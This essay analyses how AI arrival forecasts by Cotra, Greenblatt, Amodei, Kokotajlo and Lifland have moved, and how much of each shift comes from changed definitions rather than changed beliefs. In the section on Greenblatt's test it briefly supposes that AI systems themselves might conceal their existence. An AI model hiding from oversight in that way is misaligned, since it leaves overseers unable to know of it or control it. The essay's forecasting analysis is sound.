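People were still arguing about Cotra's original date in December 2025. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (Yudkowsky, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, criticised Open Philanthropy for relying on an estimate that put AGI 30 years away. Matthew Barnett replied that the estimate was for TAI, and quoted Cotra's definition with its tenfold growth. He thought 2050 was still a reasonable median for TAI and gave 2045 as his own.

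Barnett is right that the two events differ, and nobody can yet say that the growth forecast has failed. However, his defence addresses only half of Cotra's method. She arrived at 2050 by estimating the cost of a model with roughly a remote worker's abilities, and told Filan that it could be somewhat less capable overall than a human. Yudkowsky therefore had some basis for reading 2050 as a date for something like AGI.

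In the 80,000 Hours interview, Cotra said that AI better than any human expert at every remote task would probably arrive in the early 2030s. That is a higher bar than the virtual human. If "probably" means that her median is no later than about 2033, her median for the virtual human must have moved at least 17 years earlier since 2020, when it was 2050. That is considerably more than the ten years in the 2022 headline, and a lower bar can't explain it.

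### Six milestones

By 2026 Cotra was forecasting a series of narrower events. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she describes them by considering what would happen to a sector of the economy if all humans stopped working in it. At present, every major sector would stop producing. Farmers have tractors and combine harvesters, but without people the machines would sit idle and everyone would starve.

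She names three points at which this would change:

- Adequacy is when machines can first keep a sector going without people, however badly.
- Parity is when removing the AIs would slow the sector down more than removing the people would.
- Supremacy is when removing the people would speed it up. Chess is already like this, since the human in a human–computer team can at best defer to the computer.

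Cotra applies each test to AI research and to AI production, which includes chip factories, the makers of their equipment, power plants and everything else needed to build and run AI. Greenblatt's post quotes her medians for the two kinds of parity, and the newsletter describes her other expectations in words:

| | AI research | AI production |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | In the next couple of years, possibly already | After research supremacy |
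| Parity | Early 2030 | Mid-2032 |
| Supremacy | Within a year of research parity | After production parity |

She thought that AI agents left to run AI research alone in early 2026 would probably get hopelessly stuck within weeks, but she wasn't sure. Nobody is likely to notice when AI reaches adequacy, because no company would hand its research to AIs that could barely do it.

Cotra also defines full automation of AI R&D, which falls somewhat beyond parity. It requires that the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and lose less than 25% of its speed. She calls the 25% "pretty arbitrary".

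Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, instead asks whether a model can train its own successor from start to finish. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) expects that this could happen within a year or two, at least as a proof of concept with a model behind the frontier. AI could pass this test while removing the researchers from a leading company would still be a disaster. "Most of AI research" is also vague without a list of the work involved. Epoch AI has made a first attempt at one, dividing AI research into more than sixty tasks and rating each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. Wiblin points out that coding is only one of the things AI researchers do, and that it takes up less of their time as AI does more of it.

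### Does a new definition double the wait?

Cotra writes that when someone expects powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can "easily double or triple" their median. She must mean the length of the wait, not the calendar year. Measured from spring 2026, her own median was nearly four years away for research parity and a little over six for production parity. Switching from the first to the second makes the wait about 60% longer, a large increase but well short of double.

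Her claim is better supported if we include research adequacy. Her rough spacing implies waits of about two years for research adequacy, four for research parity and six for production parity, so the longer two are double and triple the shortest. But adequacy is a very low bar, and few people would call a system "powerful AI" if it could barely keep a research programme going.

The same gap between milestones matters more as they get closer. Cotra's forecast puts research parity and production parity about two and a half years apart. In 2020, when she was forecasting an event 30 years away, a gap that size would have lengthened the wait by about 8%. If her medians haven't changed by the start of 2029, one milestone will be about a year away and the other about three and a half years away.

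The gap between a forecaster's medians for two events can differ from the time he expects to pass between them. Greenblatt's medians for AI R&D parity and TED-AI are about 3.5 years apart, but if parity arrives before 2035, he expects TED-AI to follow in about 1.75 years. The gap between the medians is larger partly because each stage of progress has some chance of taking a very long time, and these chances add up, pushing the later median further out. He also expects the second stage to be shorter if the first one is. The 3.5-year figure is the right one for measuring definitional drift, because his published date would move that far if he switched events, while the 1.75-year figure is better for planning what to do after parity.

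Greenblatt's dates also show why definitions need checking when comparing forecasts of similar milestones. He puts research parity in early 2031, about a year later than Cotra does, and production parity in late 2034, more than two years later than she does. But his definition of production parity also requires AI to reach parity at winning wars, which may explain some of the difference in their production parity dates.

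### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines the milestone that Cotra prefers to AGI. A population of AIs is self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely after every human had died. The AIs would have to operate robots to repair power plants, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build data centres, and they would eventually have to find substitutes for whatever ran out.

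Like growth, self-sufficiency depends on what people do with the technology. AI might be capable of maintaining the power grid while humans still did it, and if the humans then vanished, the AIs might not be able to build enough robots in time. Planned Obsolescence presents this dependence as an advantage. Cotra doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and thinks that anyone who expects a longer delay has a real disagreement with her about the future. She forecast that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years and thought it might exist within five.

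The journalist Timothy B. Lee accepts the definition but gives a median of 50 years, with a less than 10% chance in the next 20. According to *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, by Cotra and Lee, he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years, but he doubts there will be enough good robots for it to control. He had seen sidewalk delivery robots work well six years earlier and expected them to be everywhere soon, but they still weren't. Humanoid robots also have clumsy hands and break down too often, and much of the know-how for running a chip factory exists only in its workers' heads.

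Cotra thinks robots are limited more by the AI that controls them than by their hardware. She also expects companies to train AI on chip workers' know-how, because automating the workers' jobs would be profitable.

Lee and Cotra also considered a weaker milestone, in which people wearing cameras and earpieces do the remaining physical jobs under an AI's direction. Lee thought this might be possible a decade or more before full self-sufficiency, but he guessed it would take tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra had suggested a thousand. His date therefore depends heavily on how many human helpers the definition allows. Both of their medians use the original definition, which allows none, so the 40-year gap between them reflects different expectations about the world.

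Cotra's dates don't quite fit together. In the conversation with Lee, she called self-sufficiency her "10-year 50% forecast", which puts the median at about 2036. But her median for production parity is mid-2032, and AI that reaches production parity should be able to run the whole production chain without people, at least badly. She may require more of self-sufficient AI, such as growth that continues indefinitely, or she may have used ten years as a round number.

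### Greenblatt keeps the event fixed

Greenblatt, who is Redwood Research's chief scientist, is a useful comparison because he has revised his forecast twice while keeping the same event and deadline. These are his chances that AI capable of fully automating AI R&D will exist by the end of 2028:

| When he held the view | Probability |
|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | About 25% |
| Later in 2025, after GPT-5 | About 15% |
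| Spring 2026 | About 26% |

In 2025 he wrote "by the start of 2029" and in 2026 "by the end of 2028", which are the same deadline. He has also consistently forecast when the capability would exist rather than when it would be used, specifying in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours that it was "not necessarily being used". In November 2025, when he interpreted Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI, Redwood Research described the automation as "fully or virtually fully" replacing human help. In 2026 he said that firing all the humans would slow progress by only about 5%.

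He may not have had exactly 5% in mind in 2025, but he presents the 2026 figure as a revision of his earlier 15%, so he evidently considers it the same event. He also points out that AI R&D parity, which he forecasts in the same post, is weaker than the full automation he had forecast before. He gives parity a 30% chance. Someone who compared that with his earlier 15% would report a rise of 15 percentage points, of which four would be drift. (His threshold is much stricter than Cotra's 25%, although both of them call the event "full automation of AI R&D".)

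Since the event and deadline stayed the same, we can look for the evidence that changed his mind. At the start of 2025, he had thought progress that year might be very fast. One sign would have been AI succeeding half the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. Progress was somewhat faster than the historical rate, but without large jumps. Redwood Research gives his reasoning. He thought that to automate AI research by the end of 2028, AI would probably first have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. The length of task AI can handle would then have to double every 96 days, but he expected it to double about every 170. He gave this first step a 25% chance, and considerable gaps would remain after it.

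He lowered his probability for the start of 2033 by much less. Steady progress made a sudden breakthrough look less likely, but it also made him more confident that the trend would continue.

In early 2026 several new models beat his expectations. He had also underestimated AI on software tasks that had easily checked results and needed few new ideas. He had expected the length of task that AI could complete with a 50% success rate to be about four times longer for this kind of work, but it now looked about 20 times longer. AI could write its own tests for such tasks and keep correcting its mistakes for as long as it took. His probability stayed below 30% because much of AI research instead involves expensive experiments and judgement.

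In 2022, Cotra raised her probability of TAI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She measured the change by comparing odds, which tripled, though part of the increase came from using a less demanding definition of TAI. Greenblatt's odds for the same event roughly halved in 2025 and doubled in 2026. The 2026 revision was slightly larger than the doubling suggests, because less time remained before the deadline.

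Small changes in a forecast may not mean much, even when the event being forecast stays the same. Greenblatt describes his probabilities as "pretty reflectively unstable", and says that in the week before he published the 2026 figures, he moved a moderate amount towards longer timelines just by thinking about it.

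## "Powerful AI" and Anthropic's dates

Like Greenblatt, Dario Amodei has made several forecasts of the same event, the arrival of "powerful AI" as he defined it in *Machines of Loving Grace* in October 2024. His 2023 forecast was for a much easier milestone, so it doesn't belong in the same series.

Amodei avoids the term "AGI" because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "sci-fi baggage and hype". He also needed a definite starting point for the benefits that his essay describes. The system he had in mind has six properties:

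- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch.
- It can use everything that a person working remotely can use, including a mouse, a keyboard, video and the internet, and uses them with more skill than the most capable humans in the world.
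- It can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when necessary, as a smart employee would.
- It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer.
- The computers that trained it can run millions of copies of it, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
- The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

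He summed this up as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Some of this concerns speed and the number of copies rather than intelligence. Amodei explained in a footnote that AI systems in 2024 already read and wrote at 10 to 100 times human speed. The number of copies depends mainly on how many chips companies buy. He told Fridman, in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, that clusters would be big enough for millions of copies within two to three years "whether we have these super powerful AIs or not".

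The third property is ambiguous. As Redwood Research points out, a task that takes "weeks" could take a person weeks or take the AI itself weeks. At 100 times human speed, a week of the AI's work equals almost two years of a person's work.

After repeating the definition in 2026, Amodei asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner". This is a higher bar than being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Fortune (2026) described the same country as having the *knowledge* of 50 million Nobel Prize winners, which is a lower bar.

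### The dated statements

In the August 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Patel asked when AI would be "kind of human level". Amodei said it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "basically like a generally well educated human" to someone who talked to it for an hour or so could arrive in two or three years, unless companies or governments slowed progress for safety reasons. But he cautioned that such a model might not yet be able to take over most AI research or seriously change the economy, and that those thresholds could come at various times afterwards.

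Patel asked how a system could pass for an educated person and still not replace workers. Amodei replied that to accelerate research, an AI has to help the thousand best experts, so being better than the average person at everything isn't enough. He added that companies take time to work out how to fit a new tool into their work.

By March 2025 his company was forecasting something much more ambitious. Announcing its recommendations to the US government, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Its definition was slightly looser than Amodei's. The AI only had to match Nobel Prize winners, and the definition didn't mention millions of copies or using a computer better than any human. The submission, Anthropic (2025), has the same definition but says only that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It also states flatly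 that the technology "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

Amodei gave his clearest probabilities in February 2026, in another interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of a country of geniuses within ten years at 90%. He reserved about 5% for disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed its chip factories, and 5% for the possibility that AI would not master tasks whose results are hard to check. Later in the conversation he raised the 90% to "99%, 95%". He also had a hunch, "more like a 50/50 thing", that it would take one to two years, or maybe one to three.

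If he sees a 50% chance that powerful AI arrives within "one to two years", his median is at the end of that range, in early 2028, or in early 2029 with the longer range. A listener may instead assume that his best guess is the middle of the range.

In June 2026, Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that powerful AI was likely if AI's scaling laws, which relate computing power to ability, held for "only a year or two longer". This is his most recent date for powerful AI itself. In a September interview, reported in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026), he called the pace of progress a warning sign and said the industry needed to slow down.

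In November, in a video for investors before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said that in less than ten years AI could make four diseases no longer major unsolved challenges for medicine, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026). In the 2024 essay, he had expected benefits like this five to ten years after powerful AI. If he still expects them to take at least five years, powerful AI would have to arrive by about the end of 2031, which is consistent with everything else he said in 2026.

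| When stated | Event | Date | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | AI that seems well educated in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | "could happen" |
| October 2024 | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could come as early as" |
| March 2025, announcement | Powerful AI, slightly looser definition | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "we expect" |
| March 2025, submission | Same as the announcement | Late 2026 or 2027 at the earliest | "could emerge as soon as" |
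| March 2025, submission | Same as the announcement | By January 2029 | "will be built" |
| January 2026 | Powerful AI, 2024 definition | One to two years | "a decent chance" |
| January 2026 | Same | The next few years | "a very strong chance" |
| February 2026 | Country of geniuses | One to two or one to three years | "50/50" hunch |
| February 2026 | Same | Within ten years | 90% |
| June 2026 | Powerful AI | One to two years, if scaling laws hold | "likely" |
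| November 2026 | Four diseases no longer major challenges | Under ten years | "could" |

### Two events or one moving target?

Between August 2023 and February 2026, Amodei's published date moved about two and a half years later, from 2025–2026 to 2028–2029. The bar also rose, because any system that met the definition of powerful AI could surely hold an hour's conversation like an educated person. By the ordering result, his belief may therefore have moved either way, or not at all. (Even this assumes that "could happen" in 2023 meant roughly a 50% chance.)

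On a charitable reading, Amodei dated two events and always expected them at different times. He distinguished them in the 2023 interview, and he published the harder definition ten months before the window for the easier event opened. The easier forecast also seems to have come true. Patel told him in February 2026 that he had been right about it, and *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* reports the same verdict. If the easier event happened on schedule, he never needed to change his belief about it, and holding that event fixed, the change in definition accounts for the entire apparent shift of two and a half years.

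Patel relied on his impression of the models, not a formal test, and he added that he felt unsatisfied. In 2023 he had assumed that such a system could automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him against assuming this, but Patel evidently still took the date to refer to a bigger event than the one Amodei described.

A critic could say that the forecasts switched from the easier event to the harder one as the easier one's date approached. Something important was forecast to be two or three years away in 2023, one to three years away in February 2026, and one or two years away that June. Someone who didn't compare the definitions would have heard much the same forecast each time.

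To choose between these readings, we would need to know what date Amodei would have given in 2023 for powerful AI. An investor presentation or internal plan from that year might contain one. A date of 2028 would support the charitable reading, while 2025 or 2026 would mean that he had moved his estimate for the harder event later as well. The closest public statement is his remark in the 2023 interview that he suspected several thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans, would "all come within a few years". If "a few" means three to five, that is August 2026 to August 2028, slightly earlier than his later median. But the phrase is vague, and none of those thresholds exactly matches powerful AI.

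Patel tried to infer Amodei's real expectations from Anthropic's spending. He asked why the company was buying computing power more cautiously than its competitors if it expected a country of geniuses so soon. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but not about how quickly the revenue would follow, which could take one or two years or, at a stretch, five. If Anthropic committed to $1 trillion a year of computing power and then took in $800 billion, it would go bankrupt. This is a sensible answer, but it means we can infer little from the spending about his date for powerful AI, because a company that expected the technology later and the revenue sooner might place the same orders.

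The record since October 2024 is easier to interpret because Amodei's definition has stayed the same. His earliest plausible date moved from 2026 to 2027 in fifteen months, so if he was equally confident in both statements, his estimate became about a year later. He doesn't seem to regard this as a revision. He told Patel that the technology had progressed about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", a margin as long as the forecast itself. By September his estimate may have been moving earlier, since CBS News used his admission that he hadn't appreciated how fast AI would progress as the title of a clip from its interview.

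He also deserves credit for not loosening his definition when 2026 came. Other people were announcing AGI by then, and he could have claimed success, but he told Patel, "I don't believe we're basically at AGI."

### Greenblatt's test

In late 2025, in the Redwood Research post on Anthropic's prediction, Ryan Greenblatt tried to make the forecast precise enough to be proved wrong. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

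- carry on AI research with almost no human help, at least about as fast as it would go with human researchers;
- do almost all the remote research and development work at any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- automate the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

It wouldn't have to do all of this work at once, because there might not be enough chips to run that many copies. Greenblatt guessed that there would be enough copies for perhaps a quarter or more of America's remote white-collar work.

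He would count the prediction as clearly falsified if AI plainly couldn't do any of the three by the start of July 2027. The deadline is generous, since he took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year. He considered AI research the easiest part to judge, at least for employees of AI companies, who can see whether their colleagues are still needed. Other jobs might take longer to assess because an AI would first have to learn the details of each one.

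The test is also lenient, because the prediction is clearly false only if AI fails at all three. If AI could run AI research by itself in July 2027 but still couldn't do most office jobs, the prediction would not have come true, but it would not be clearly false under this test.

A company might also have powerful AI and keep it secret. Greenblatt expected strong public evidence to follow soon anyway, and Amodei told Patel that if the country of geniuses existed, "everyone in Washington would know it". *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* mostly agrees, unless the company or the geniuses themselves conceal that they exist.

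Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require much faster progress than existing trends. METR's measurements suggested that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 16 hours, and about 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, which is far from automating a research laboratory. He thought that only a large breakthrough could close the gap in time, and that such breakthroughs come roughly once a decade in AI. He also thought another one to four years might pass between AI doing all of a company's engineering and powerful AI.

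He had most sympathy for the counterargument that AI could barely do software engineering on its own eighteen months earlier and was now fairly good at it, so another eighteen months might be enough to make it fully capable. He accepted this as a reason to be less certain of the trend.

He also complained that Anthropic had offered hardly any predictions that people could check sooner. He therefore reconstructed the path Anthropic might expect by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length. On this path, AI fully automates research engineering in December 2026 and AI research in February 2027, and powerful AI arrives in March. Greenblatt himself expected AI to make engineers only about 1.75 times as productive by December 2026.

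It is now December 2026, and the public evidence suggests that AI has missed the first of these milestones. Google DeepMind reported in October that about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's prospectus as making "closing the loop", or AI that improves itself, the core of the business plan, so it was still a goal that month.

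ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic is developing its systems twice as quickly as last year. But doubling the pace of development is far short of replacing the researchers, and extra chips and staff could explain part of the increase. Powerful AI in March 2027 now looks very unlikely on Greenblatt's path, though the path was his guess at Anthropic's view, and Anthropic never endorsed it.

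### One prediction that came due

Amodei did make one prediction with an early deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it in twelve. In late 2025 Greenblatt believed that the 90% prediction had not come true, although he called the situation complicated. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that it had come true "at least at some places", including Anthropic and many of its customers.

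Amodei didn't say whose code he meant in the original prediction. He also complained that people thought he was predicting that companies would no longer need 90% of their software engineers. In the series of milestones he described, AI first writes 90% of the lines, then all of them, then does 90% of an engineer's whole job, including testing and setting up machines, and then all of it. Only later does demand for engineers fall by 90%. A headline about "90% of coding" could refer to the first, third or last of these milestones, which could be years apart.

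### "We expect" and "could"

Greenblatt didn't know how likely Anthropic thought its forecast was. "We expect" sounds like more than 50%, but "could emerge as soon as" might mean only 25%. He took the statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration" to imply a probability of perhaps 80% by January 2029, which is compatible with either figure for early 2027. He assumed 50% for the sake of argument.

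The choice of wording affects how much we should learn if the forecast fails. Greenblatt gave failure a 94% chance. If Anthropic gave it 50%, failure is about 1.9 times as likely on his view as on Anthropic's, which is modest evidence in his favour. If Anthropic gave it 75%, the ratio is only 1.25, and failure would barely favour his view. Failure would therefore count less against Anthropic under the weaker wording, but the forecast would also have given the government less information.

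The stronger wording seems to have come from a retelling. Anthropic's announcement attributes "we expect" to *Machines of Loving Grace*, where Amodei had written only that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" and might take much longer. Amodei also restated this earliest date as an expected one in February 2026, when he told Patel that he had said "we'll get that in 2026, maybe 2027" and that this was his hunch.

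Amodei may have believed the stronger version all along and written cautiously. In the 2023 interview, after warning that AI might enable biological attacks in two or three years, he said the chance was not 100% and "could be 50-50". If he can use "might" to mean a chance of about half, perhaps he can use "could" the same way, and Greenblatt's 50% was a fair guess. But Amodei may also have misremembered, as the cancer patients did when they described their earlier health. The essay is better evidence of what he was willing to commit to in 2024.

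### The definition in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. In 2023 Amodei told Patel that models were only beginning to prove "relatively simple" theorems. AI has now proved major open ones, so it has met that part of the definition.

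The same property also covers novels and biology. In February 2026, Amodei listed writing a novel and making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR among the tasks he was least sure AI would master, because the results are hard to check. By contrast, a computer can verify every step of a formal mathematical proof, so the Riemann proof is weak evidence that AI can do Nobel-level biology, let alone write an extremely good novel.

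More work remained on the second property, using a computer better than the most capable humans. Amodei told Patel in February that AI still wasn't reliable enough at this, and that this was one of the things delaying deployment. Scores on OSWorld, a test of computer use, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months, so the gap may have narrowed considerably since February.

Google DeepMind's 88% is relevant to the third property, working alone for days or weeks as a smart employee would. It measures how many code changes the company's engineers contributed to, which may overstate how many needed them, since they may have stayed involved out of caution or habit. But even if half of those contributions were unnecessary, 44% of the code changes would still have needed a person. AI was writing most of the company's production code at the time, but it could not yet take charge of the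 work.

It is unclear whether AI meets the fourth property, because Amodei didn't specify how well it has to control robots and equipment. For example, an AI that can switch on a centrifuge arguably meets it.

Powerful AI requires all six properties, so it arrives only when the last of them does. A coherent forecaster's median date for powerful AI can't be earlier than her latest median for any single property, and it may be later than all of them. Suppose she gives each property an 80% chance of arriving by the end of 2028. If the properties were independent, the chance of having all six by then would be 0.8 to the sixth power, or about 26%. Better models tend to improve at several things together, so the combined chance would be higher, but it can't exceed 80%.

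Amodei has argued that this unevenness may not matter much. In a footnote to the 2026 essay, he wrote that AI models were "advancing fairly uniformly along every dimension". If so, models should gain the abilities they still lack soon after they can prove theorems, and the date they meet the whole definition will be close to the date they meet any part of it. But in 2023 he told Patel that AI reaches the human range at different times for different tasks, and that he wouldn't have expected this ten years earlier. So far, the gap between proving the Riemann hypothesis and handling a code change without help fits his 2023 description better.

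## Automated coders and top-expert AI: the Kokotajlo and Lifland record

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, have split the path to superintelligence into separate thresholds and given a date for each, whereas Dario Amodei has forecast a single event defined by six properties. Kokotajlo and Lifland have also published their past medians for AGI, usually with the statement each is based on, so readers can check what they were forecasting at the time.

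### The thresholds

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, defined the superhuman coder (SC). A company has an SC if it could use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The tasks include building experiments but not choosing which ones to run.

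In December 2025 the group switched its headline coding milestone to the Automated Coder (AC). AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) says this milestone requires AIs using 5% of a company's computing power to be as productive on their own as its human coders would be without AI. This is Ajeya Cotra's "parity" applied to coding. A company that reached the milestone might still keep its engineers, because people and AIs together could do more than either alone.

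Suppose a company has 100 engineers, all as good as its best engineer. An automated coder (AC) has to match the output of those 100 people. A superhuman coder (SC) would supply 3,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as an engineer. That is the raw labour of 90,000 engineers, though so many workers would get in each other's way. Any SC therefore meets the standard for an AC, which a much weaker system could also meet.

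The superhuman AI researcher (SAR) adds "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. In *AI 2027*, a SAR had to match a team in which every researcher was as good as the project's best, sped up 30 times and made 30 times larger. The group's December 2025 definition kept the name but dropped the 30-fold increases in speed and size, which made it much easier to meet.

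TED-AI is AI that is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Under a more detailed definition, it must be able to fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. The two definitions don't quite match, since most remote jobs don't need a top expert.

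Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a much higher threshold. It must exceed the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional.

### Kokotajlo's series

The AI Futures Project charted Kokotajlo's "AGI median" from 2018 to January 2026. Here are the same dates with the event that each statement was about:

| When held | Median | What the statement was about | Same event as the row above? |
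|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070, inferred | 30% chance of human–machine intelligence parity by 2040 | |
| Early 2020 | 2050, inferred | 40% chance of HLMI by 2040 | Unclear |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" | No |
| August 2021 | 2029 | "AI timelines", event not named | Unclear |
| Early 2022 | 2029 | "My timelines", event not named | Probably |
| December 2022 | 2027 | "Overall timelines", event not named | Probably |
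| November 2023 | 2027 | Automation of 99% of fully remote jobs | Not exactly |
| February 2024 | 2027 | "AGI", undefined | Not exactly |
| January 2025 | 2027 | "AGI", undefined | Yes |
| February 2025 | 2028 | "AGI", undefined | Yes |
| April 2025 | 2028 | The intelligence explosion | No |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | "AGI timelines", in a comment on Ryan Greenblatt's views | No |
| November 2025 | 2030 | "Our timelines", compared with *AI 2027* | Unclear |
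| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI | Unclear |

(The group also lists 2027 for January 2024, when it began drafting *AI 2027*, but quotes no statement from that month.)

The 40-year fall in the median between 2018 and November 2020 is the least reliable part of the series. Kokotajlo never stated the first two medians. The group inferred them from the probabilities he gave for 2040, so an increase of ten percentage points became a shift of twenty years. The other twenty years came with a switch from HLMI to the point of no return, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes as the point after which "human decisions can no longer change how things play out". AI could reach that point before it could do every task, so the switch may have lowered the bar. If it did, the ordering result implies that the earlier median doesn't show whether Kokotajlo's beliefs changed.

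Even so, the switch probably explains only a small part of the drop, because Kokotajlo expects the milestones to come in quick succession. A reader's summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives his median for the time from AC to superintelligence as 1.5 years. If he expected a similar gap in 2020, changing milestones could not have moved his date twenty years earlier. But he may have expected longer gaps then, and the published series has no side-by-side estimates from that year.

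From August 2021 on, every date in the series falls between 2027 and the end of 2030. The best evidence that these entries belong together is Kokotajlo's remark in February 2025 that his AGI median was "up from the 2027 it's been at since 2022". This remark covers the entries from December 2022 to February 2025, including the one about remote jobs. The quotations for the two earlier entries, August 2021 and early 2022, come from later statements in which he recalled what he had thought.

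The remote-jobs entry is also the closest match in wording to the detailed definition of TED-AI. In November 2023 he gave 2027 for automating 99% of those jobs, and in January 2026 he gave December 2030 for a system that could automate 95% of them. If we ignore the smaller differences in wording, his timeline lengthened by at least about three and a half years, since the date moved later even though the requirement became slightly easier. Under the short definition, which refers to top experts, the requirement became harder, so his timeline could have lengthened by less.

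The group says it treats the series as a single quantity because AGI medians are the statistic for which it has "the most past data on our views, including many public statements". That is a good reason to collect the medians, but it doesn't mean they all forecast the same event. In its December 2025 post, the group said it had basically abandoned the term AGI and used it only to "vaguely gesture" at a whole bundle of milestones. For the chart, it defines AGI as TED-AI and applies that definition to statements made years before the term TED-AI existed. Lifland seems unsure what one of those statements referred to. He told AXRP that when they began writing, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for broadly superhuman AI, "this definition of AGI or maybe superintelligence".

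### Lifland's series

| When held | Median | What the statement was about | Same event as the row above? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2041, not in the AGI series | Weakly general AI, on Metaculus | |
| 2021 | 2060 | Transformative AI (TAI) | No |
| July 2022 | 2050 | Apparently TAI | Probably |
| January 2024 | 2038 | AGI, in a workshop survey | No |
| Mid-2024 | 2035 | AGI, no statement quoted | Probably |
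| December 2024 | 2032 | AGI, no statement quoted | Probably |
| April 2025 | 2031 | TED-AI, from his SC median plus a year | Probably |
| July 2025 | 2033 | AGI, no statement quoted | Probably |
| November 2025 | 2035 | AGI | Probably |
| January 2026 | January 2035 | TED-AI | Probably |

His move from 2060 to 2050 looks like a real change of belief. He had roughly adopted Holden Karnofsky's probabilities for TAI, then found that he had badly underestimated progress on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. His next move, from 2050 to 2038, coincided with a switch from TAI to AGI. Neither TAI nor AGI strictly implies the other, so the ordering result doesn't help here. He no longer remembers exactly why he changed his mind, but suggests GPT-4 and Cotra's 2022 revision as likely reasons.

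He gives reasons for most of the later steps. He moved his estimate to 2032 because of early versions of the group's own model and higher scores than he expected on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. In mid-2024 he had brought his estimate forward by three years, at least partly because he was "spending a bunch of time around people with shorter timelines". That was also a change of belief, but the reason for it shouldn't persuade anyone else.

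The smallest changes on the chart may come from rounding. When someone gave only a year, Lifland plotted its midpoint, so his own "2035" from November 2025 appears as 2035.5 and his "January 2035" from two months later appears as 2035.0. The chart therefore shows his timeline shortening by half a year, though he may not have changed his mind.

### What the newspapers compared

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast. *The Guardian*'s headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and *The Independent*, *Inc* and the *Daily Mirror* ran similar stories. The AI Futures Project replied that the articles contained substantial errors.

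Some news coverage implied that the group had been confident about 2027. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) had explained, in a note added in November 2025, that 2027 was only its authors' modal (most likely) year. *The Guardian*, *The Independent*, the *Mirror* and *The Washington Post* then compared that mode with the new model's output when every input is set to its median. The *Post* also compared it with the new medians Kokotajlo had tweeted.

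The same four papers took their new dates from the group's website and presented them as Kokotajlo's. By default, the site showed the model's results with Lifland's inputs. These results also differed from Lifland's own forecasts, because he adjusts what the model produces. In January 2026, his median for AC was about 1.5 years later than the model's, to allow for its mistakes, and his median for TED-AI was about 1.5 years earlier, because he thought the model made the final stages too slow.

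These errors could add up to several years. Comparing the old mode of 2027 with Lifland's median of January 2035 would suggest a delay of about seven and a half years, but Kokotajlo's own median moved by about two and a half, from 2028 to December 2030.

The group accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It changed the website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default.

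### Why the dates moved later in 2025

Newspapers correctly reported that timelines had lengthened. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Lifland's median for TED-AI became about three and a half years later, a bigger change than Kokotajlo's. Most of the change came from corrections to their model rather than from AI progressing more slowly than they had expected.

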